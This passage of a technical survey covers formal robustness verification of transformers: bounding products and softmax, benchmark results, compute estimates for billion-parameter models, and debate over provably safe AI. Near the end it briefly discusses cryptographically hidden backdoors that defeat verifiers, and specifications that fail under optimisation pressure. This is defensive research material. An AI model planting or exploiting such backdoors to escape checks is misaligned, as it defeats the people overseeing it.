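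The inequality (b − q)(k − c) ≥ 0 gives a second upper limit, qk ≤ cq + bk − bc. Two similar formulas give lower limits on the product. The verifier bounds a whole score by adding up the limits for the m products in it.

For example, let q = 1 + x and k = 1 − x, with x between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 − x², which never exceeds 1. Both q and k range from 0 to 2, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 4. The linear upper limits, 2q and 2k, can each reach 4 as well. But their average, q + k, is always 2, so averaging them halves the upper limit.

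*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used one fixed upper limit and one fixed lower limit for every product. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead mixes two upper limits, and likewise two lower limits, and tunes the proportions much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reaches the same formula by writing the smaller of the two upper limits with a ReLU and then applying the usual relaxation to that ReLU.

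The error of a single limit is at most (b − a)(d − c). At small perturbation radii, both ranges shrink in proportion to the radius, so the error shrinks with the square of the radius. But it never reaches zero while both factors vary, whereas a stable ReLU adds no error. Splitting is also less effective than on a ReLU, because halving the range of q only halves the largest error in the product.

### Softmax and normalization

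Softmax weights must add up to 1, but a verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores this constraint. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a score between −1 and 1 and a value of 10. The output is always 10 because the weights add up to 1. But each weight can lie between about 0.12 and 0.88, so separate bounds allow outputs from about 2.4 to 17.6.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for softmax and tests them on three MNIST networks with attention. In 2024, Shi and colleagues ran their own verifier, GenBaB, on the same networks at a perturbation radius of 0.02. Out of 500 images, GenBaB proved robustness for 450 on the smallest network, 455 on the middle one and 232 on the largest. An attack succeeded on some of the other images, leaving at most 463, 479 and 482 that could be proved robust. GenBaB proved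 97% of these on the smallest network but only 48% on the largest, even though the largest was the hardest to attack. This is some of the clearest evidence that larger attention layers are harder to verify, but it comes from only three networks.

Layer normalization also makes verification harder because it divides each token's numbers by their standard deviation, which depends on the input. Many experiments avoid this division. Shi and colleagues removed it in 2020, which made their bounds tighter and left accuracy about the same. Liu and colleagues' standard transformers omit it too. The competition's vision transformers use batch normalization, which is linear because it divides by numbers that stay fixed after training. These models are easier to verify than ordinary transformers of the same size.

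### Longer sequences

Each attention layer computes n² scores for n tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores. In backward bound computation, a pass that starts from one token must also carry coefficients for every other token once it reaches an attention layer. With L sub-layers, the number of coefficient matrices grows as L²n².

In 2020, Shi and colleagues reduced this to L²n by working forward through the attention layers and writing each token's numbers as linear functions of only the changed words. The reduction depends on few words changing. On small sentence classifiers with one changed word, combining forward and backward bounds took 24 to 27 seconds, compared with 140 to 181 seconds for backward bounds alone, and proved almost the same radii. Working forward through the whole network took 12 to 15 seconds but proved smaller radii, with the average falling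 from 0.136 to 0.084 in one test.

### Sentence classifiers

The 2020 experiments used models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The models had one to three layers, and the largest had about 1.6 million weights outside its embeddings. In each query, one word's embedding could move by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. For ten sentences from each of two datasets, Yelp and SST, Shi and colleagues looked for the largest ε they could prove safe.

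They also tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the prediction. The critical radius is at most this distance and may be smaller, because a point between words may also change the prediction.

| Reviews | Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
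| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

The last column barely changes with depth, so the deeper models were not clearly more fragile. The provable radius shrank mainly because the bounds became looser. With interval bounds, each extra layer cut the radius by a factor of several hundred or more. With linear bounds, the radius shrank much less, but on Yelp it still fell from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too difficult to bound tightly at the time.

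*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which uses a form of zonotope adapted to attention. DeepT certified average perturbation radii 28 times larger than those certified by the best earlier method.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran 140 queries on each of ten models. Eight were standard transformers with up to six layers of width 512. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed language model with four layers, trained to classify reviews. TinyBERT's layers are more complicated but contain only about 4.6 million weights, roughly half as many as the six-layer models. Each query again changed one word's embedding, this time limiting the sum of the absolute changes to its entries.

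The next table gives the average time to find the largest provable radius on two Nvidia A6000 GPUs. "Fixed" is the 2020 method, and "tuned" is the method that adjusts the mix of limits for each product.

| Model | SST, fixed | SST, tuned | Yelp, fixed | Yelp, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 5.8 s | 0.08 s | 2.7 s |
| 2 layers | 0.17 s | 14.7 s | 0.17 s | 13.0 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 102 s | 0.92 s | 78 s |
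| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 974 s | 8.1 s | 673 s |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.3 s | 281 s | 2.3 s | 175 s |

Tuning made little difference on one layer but raised the provable radius by up to 3.6 times on six. It took 34 to 97 times as long as the fixed method. This ratio does not grow with depth, which means only that both methods slow down at a similar rate. Liu and colleagues suggest, based on the ratio, that tuning should scale to more complex models, but going from three layers to six made each method about 9 to 11 times slower. Counting multiplications would predict a factor of about four. The times include a binary search over radii, which may account for some of the difference.

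All these methods are incomplete. Liu and colleagues mention an exact method for transformers that replace softmax with a simpler function, sparsemax, but describe it as less scalable.

### Vision transformers

GenBaB extends branch and bound to products, exponentials and other curved functions. Before verification, it computes the best point to split each possible input range of these functions and stores the results in a table. Building the table took 746 seconds for the vision transformers, but it only has to be done once per model.

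The main tests used four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 transformers, with a perturbation radius of 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per verification query. Shi and colleagues had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those that an attack could cause the model to misclassify. The table shows how many of the remaining verification queries α,β-CROWN proved with different kinds of splits. An attention head is one of several sets of query, key and value vectors that a layer computes in parallel.

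| Model | Queries | No splits | Splits on ReLUs only | Splits on all curved functions too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Search raised the number of proofs from 22 to 242, and splitting on ReLUs alone gave 235 of them. Either the products and softmax added little error at this small radius, or splitting them did little to reduce it. DeepT, which does not split, proved only two of the 300 queries, although the filtering put such methods at a disadvantage.

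The α,β-CROWN team used this work to create the competition's vision transformer benchmark. Its two models have two or three layers and, according to Ladner and colleagues, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, the team made them shallow and narrow because vision transformers are hard to verify. The team trained both models adversarially and, for one, added a penalty on loose interval bounds.

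In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 62.5% of these queries. It decided almost the same share of the CIFAR-100 queries, which had the same 100-second limit and number of varying inputs but used networks with more than 30 times as many parameters. This suggests that transformers reach the limits of current verifiers at a much smaller size. The comparison doesn't measure exactly how much harder attention makes verification, because the two benchmarks also differ in how the networks were trained and how the proposers filtered the images.

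Other results look better but involve easier queries. Verifiers proved every attention query from Troxell and colleagues that they supported, but those queries are true for simple mathematical reasons. The competition's much larger cGAN models also include vision transformers, but only five inputs vary, and the published table does not list the transformers' sizes separately.

### Changes to embeddings are not changes to text

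A small change to a word's embedding usually produces a vector that corresponds to no word, whereas a small change to a pixel usually produces another possible image. If the allowed region contains no other word, the proof doesn't show that the prediction would stay the same when a word is replaced. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their queries have this problem, although the same mathematics could apply to sound or images, whose values vary continuously. The 2020 table isn't enough to judge how serious the problem is, because it gives the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction, not to the nearest word of any kind.

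A region large enough to include a word's synonyms may also contain unrelated words and many points that correspond to no word. A violation at one of those points makes the query false even if every real replacement is safe. No region around the existing embeddings covers inserting or deleting a word, because that changes the number of tokens.

Every replacement for a single word can be checked without a verifier, since a vocabulary of 30,000 words takes 30,000 forward passes per position. Verification becomes useful when many words can change together. If each of 20 words has five permitted versions, there are about 9.5 × 10^13 possible sentences, but a verifier can cover them all with 20 boxes, one around each word's permitted embeddings. Bonaert and colleagues proved robustness for long sentences in which any word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking the combinations one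 by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Another approach is to build the set of allowed inputs from whole sentences. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this with groups of five paraphrases for BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model with about 4.4 million parameters. The method checks whether an attention head keeps giving its highest weight to the same token, which does not guarantee anything about the model's final answer. Softmax never changes which score is highest, so the method can skip it and compare the scores directly. In BERT-tiny's first layer, it can also represent the products of queries and keys exactly. The paraphrase sets revealed differences between first-layer heads that an ordinary ball around the embeddings did not.

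### Proving average accuracy

A model with a finite set of possible inputs can be verified without defining a region around an embedding. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the average accuracy of tiny transformers trained to find the largest number in a short sequence. Each of the main models reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has one attention head, no ReLUs, a width of 32 and roughly 8,000 weights.

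The most direct proof runs the model on all 64^4, or 16.8 million, sequences and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the computation grows exponentially with sequence length. Sequences of ten numbers would require about 1.2 × 10^18 runs.

A shorter proof relies on knowing how the model works. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the number it attends to most into the output. The proof can therefore group sequences by their largest number, their last number (which supplies the query) and a competing number, then check the worst case in each group. If the correct answer still scores highest in that case, the whole group is correct. Otherwise, the proof counts the whole group as wrong, which may underestimate the accuracy. The computation now grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens (64³ is only 262,144) and only polynomially with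 the length of the sequence.

Even shorter proofs replace the model's weight matrices with simpler patterns that capture most of what they do. These proofs must then allow for the worst-case effect of whatever the patterns leave out. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but proofs based on a more faithful account of the model's mechanism gave stronger ones. The main obstacle they identify is similar to the looseness of interval bounds. The parts left out of different matrices may largely cancel in the real model, but without an explanation of those parts, a proof must add up their worst cases.

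## Can the measured trends be extended to models with billions of parameters?

No published trend extends to models with billions of parameters. One of the largest transformers that researchers have verified has about 9.4 million weights. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 750 times larger, and nobody has verified the same property on a family of models that spans such a range. We can still roughly estimate the total computation from the work per bound and the number of subproblems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, computing one round of bounds looks feasible, at least for short inputs. The number of subproblems is the more likely obstacle, because it depends on how loose those bounds are.

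### The trouble with extending a curve

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. *Veriphi* (2026) describes a verifier applied to a model that plans how Airbus's Beluga cargo planes carry their loads. The model has 105.8 million parameters and 23,840 inputs, and the verifier proved 4 of 10 queries, taking 2.6 seconds per query on average. Troxell and colleagues' exclusive-pair networks have at most a few hundred neurons, yet NeuralSAT failed on 8 of 14 of them. The competition results cannot establish a trend either, because teams choose the benchmarks by vote and the time limit discourages queries that nobody expects to finish.

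Even good measurements on small models would not determine the shape of the curve. In the 2020 experiment on Yelp reviews, the radius provable with linear bounds fell from 0.483 with one layer to 0.149 with two and 0.072 with three. A power law fits all three points well and predicts a radius of about 0.001 at 32 layers. But adding the third layer roughly halved the radius, and if each further layer does the same, the radius at 32 layers would be about 10^−10. These predictions differ by a factor of about nine million, and results from three small models are not enough to tell which is closer.

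### One round of bounds

A model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers of 11,000 hidden units each has 352,000 hidden units per token. We treat each unit as a single ReLU, which is simpler than what many language models use.

Suppose the verifier finds each unit's limits with separate backward passes, as CROWN does. A pass runs through the layers below the unit, which on average hold half the weights. It therefore takes about 3.5 billion multiplications for the lower limit and as many for the upper one. The total for one token is

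352,000 × 7 × 10^9 ≈ 2.5 × 10^15.

With 1,000 tokens there are 1,000 times as many units as with one, and each pass has to carry coefficients for up to 1,000 tokens, so the total is about a million times larger. The figures in the table are based on an assumed GPU speed of 10^14 multiplications per second, a round figure for a data-centre chip.

| | One token | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 352,000 | 352 million |
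| Multiplications to find all their limits | 2.5 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Time on one GPU | 25 seconds | 290 days |
| Multiplications for one bound on the output | 7 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Output bounds per GPU per day | 1.2 billion | 1.2 million |

A thousand GPUs would finish the longer computation in about seven hours. Training this model on a trillion tokens takes about three multiplications per weight per token, or 2 × 10^22 in all. One round of bounds for a 1,000-token prompt would therefore take about an eighth as much computation as training the model, and would cover only one query.

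The 1,000-token figure should be roughly halved for most language models, because they process text from left to right and each token depends only on earlier ones. But the verifier also needs limits for the queries, keys, values and scores in the attention layers, which could triple or quadruple the total. The left-to-right order also means that if only the last token of a long prompt can change, everything computed from the earlier tokens stays fixed, and the total is close to the one-token figure.

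Some evidence suggests that the memory requirement is manageable. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed CROWN bounds on a network with one hidden layer and about 1.07 billion weights, and the whole computation, with a batch of 2,048 inputs, fitted on one GPU. However, such a network avoids most of the computation estimated here, because interval arithmetic gives the exact limits of its hidden neurons. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also reported only memory use, not running times.

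Tuned bounds need far more memory. If each unit's bounds use their own set of slopes, the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 62 billion slopes for one token, or roughly 250 gigabytes. Sharing slopes within each layer, as Wang and colleagues do, cuts the number to about 5.5 million. Even on one of the competition's CIFAR-100 networks, which are much smaller, Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the slopes took up more than 4 gigabytes, compared with about 95 megabytes for the weights.

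### Looseness and splits

After the first round, a verifier can keep the hidden units' limits and compute only a new output bound for each subproblem. At 1.2 billion output bounds per day, one GPU could search a full tree with 29 levels of splits in a day for one token, or 19 levels for 1,000 tokens.

Suppose that a proof requires checking every combination of states for 100 of the 352,000 neurons, or 0.03% of them. Each neuron has two states, so there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, final subproblems. The GPU would need about 3 × 10^18 years for the one-token query, and a million GPUs would still need 3 × 10^12 years.

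Nobody knows how many neurons a verifier would have to split. Tjeng and colleagues found that 0.65% of the neurons were unstable in a large MNIST network with certified training. The same share of 352,000 neurons would be about 2,300 per token. The MNIST network needed only eight subproblems per image on average, so most of its unstable neurons hardly affected the proof. But its training penalised loose bounds, which ordinary language-model training does not do.

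The bounds could also be too loose for any practical amount of splitting to help, as they were on the CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons in the SDP-CROWN experiment. A language model has more layers, many more neurons, and attention layers whose products add further error to the bounds.

### Proofs that already exist for large language models

A model's size alone does not rule out proving something about it. *Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of neural network computations, reports that earlier systems handled language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes per run. Such a proof shows a customer that the provider ran the promised weights on the customer's prompt and returned the true output. It covers only that prompt, whereas a verification query must cover every allowed input, which can make the number of subproblems grow extremely fast.

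Researchers have also verified pieces of language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the stand-in networks used to interpret these models. A stand-in approximates part of a layer, but only a few of its units are active at a time, and each unit has a readable label, such as a topic. The labels are informative about the original only if the stand-in behaves like it. Ladner and Althoff therefore subtracted one network's output from the other's and used a verifier to bound the largest difference, δ, over a set of inputs.

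Ladner and Althoff's main results concern GPT-2, an early language model, but they also tested the stand-ins of open models with up to 2 billion parameters. They check one layer at a time. Ideally, the verifier would start with all allowed synonyms for the words in a sentence and carry that set through every earlier layer. Because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", they instead enclose the internal values that altered sentences produce at each layer in a region. Nothing guarantees that the values for every altered sentence stay inside these regions, so the results for separate layers do not combine into a proof about the whole model.

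For the first layer, the verifier typically proved that the difference was below 1 in every coordinate. Its bounds were larger for later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds cannot be the whole explanation. Retraining one stand-in to be easier to verify cut the provable difference by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence.

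GPT-2 itself accounts for part of this. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, its next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases. No improvement in verification could prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases, because it doesn't.

### Stating the property

Local robustness is easy to write down because the allowed inputs form a box, but a rule about every possible prompt needs a different kind of input set. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,477 prompts of 1,000 tokens. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try all of them in the worst case, since any prompt it skipped might break the rule. They conclude that verification needs input sets with a compact description, such as the set of sentences that follow a given grammar.

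One proposal is to approximate a transformer by a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states for which many questions are easier to answer. But building the automaton requires a table with a row and a column for every string up to some length. With 30,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has about 8 × 10^17 entries. The construction also covers only one-layer transformers, and because the automaton is an approximation, the two could still behave differently on a rare prompt.

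The required output can be even harder to specify than the inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so a formal definition would need a detailed model of the world. Forbidding advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may match our judgement on ordinary answers but fail once a system is optimised against it.

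A second neural network could classify which answers are harmful. The property would then be precise, but the verifier would have to analyse both networks, and a proof would not rule out harmful answers that the second network misclassifies as harmless.

Stating a property and proving it are separate problems. "The output never contains this 20-character password" is easy to state, but proving it for a language model over all prompts is far beyond current verifiers. A short program that blocks any answer containing the password makes the property true of the combined system, whatever the model does, and proving that program correct is routine. The same approach can't guarantee that "the advice is never harmful", because nobody can write a program that checks for harm.

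### Proofs about the system around the model

Prominent advocates of formal guarantees do not expect to verify a large language model directly. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) write that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy formal verification. They propose using AI to discover algorithms and to write ordinary programs, along with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. Secure hardware would run only programs with valid proofs.

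Dalrymple and colleagues also allow guarantees about an AI's outputs, even if the AI remains a black box. Their scheme has a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that connects the two. They accept guarantees weaker than a proof. On their scale from 0 to 10, level 8 requires a verifier that can report how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered, and level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee.

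Specifying how a whole system must behave can avoid the hardest specifications. For example, nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image, but it is much easier to specify that a self-driving car must not hit anyone. A simple backup controller can enforce a smaller set of rules when the main system leaves the conditions it was designed for.

Sceptics doubt that these proofs would cover the most important dangers. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. It supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety, and argues that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A proof about a machine also applies only to the machine it describes, so someone still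 has to check that the real one was built that way and that nobody has altered it.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also give a way to account for errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

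(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001, (1 − ε)^n is about 90% after n = 100 steps but 37% after 1,000, so a guarantee over many steps needs an extremely accurate model.

They add that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This reply is weaker than it looks because a planner can use a rough model and correct its mistakes as it goes, whereas a proof has to cover every case in advance.

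The two sides therefore disagree more about how much safety can come from verifying everything other than the network than about verifying the network itself. The sceptics' case is strongest for harms that depend on human bodies or decisions, which nobody can model precisely. It is weaker for computer security, where the system is itself a formal object. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a proof that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.

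### Could AI find shorter proofs?

AI systems now prove major theorems, which makes the proposals about ordinary software much more realistic than they were in 2023. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the models of late 2025 as a step change in formal proof. Donaldson had never used the proof language Lean but completed a sizeable proof in it with AI help. The work of writing proofs had been one of the main obstacles to verifying software. The operating-system kernel seL4, for example, has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof.

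A small conventional program can check such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts the size of a checker at a few hundred lines. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they meant to prove. In *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), an AI agent proved the final correctness theorems for a program that learns simple state machines. The paper describes reading the theorem statements as the task that remains for the human reviewer.

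So far this work concerns programs, not trained networks. Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to build verified software for serving language models. The project could show that the software runs the model correctly, but not that the model behaves well.

Programs are easier to reason about than trained networks because people write each part of a program for a purpose, and a proof can follow the same structure. A trained network comes with no explanation of its parts, but where one exists, the proof can be very short. A person can prove the TwinStream property in a sentence, by pointing out that the two copies cancel, yet several verifiers had difficulty proving it. An AI able to find such patterns could replace a huge search with a few lines of argument.

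Another route is to extract a readable program from the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what it had learned into Python code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. That proof covers the network only if someone also proves that the network and the code always agree, which is the kind of comparison Ladner and Althoff found difficult even for single layers. For addition we can discard the network and keep the code, but no one has a readable program that does what a language model does.

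Suppose an approximate explanation of a model ignores 1,000 small effects, each of which changes the output by at most 0.01. If their signs are random, together they change the output by about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for a change of 10. Gross and colleagues met this obstacle in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They suggest that future work might estimate typical behaviour instead of proving worst-case bounds, which would give up the guarantee.

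Froese and colleagues show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of layers even when the number of inputs is fixed. Like their theorem about inputs, this is a worst-case bound, so a particular 32-layer model may still have a structure that allows a short proof, though complexity theory doesn't guarantee one.

Some true properties of some networks very probably have no short proof, so even a better prover could not find one. Finding a violation is NP-complete, and if every true property had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

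Deliberate tampering could create hard cases for verification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect. A fast method that could prove a clean version of such a model has no backdoor would fail on the tampered version, so it would tell the two apart and break the cryptography. The same argument applies to any AI prover that can't break the cryptography.

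An experiment that needs fairly little compute could change the forecast for ordinary models. Researchers could train language models of the same design, from 10 million to a billion weights, and measure the unstable neurons and the relaxation gap for the same small set of input changes. This would require computing bounds but no search. If the gap grew slowly, direct verification of a narrow property would look much more plausible. A proof covering every layer of GPT-2 would also be strong evidence that verification can scale, as would an AI-written proof about an ordinarily trained network that is far shorter than the search it replaces. However, if attacks kept finding violations as models grew, better verifiers would matter less because the properties would be false.
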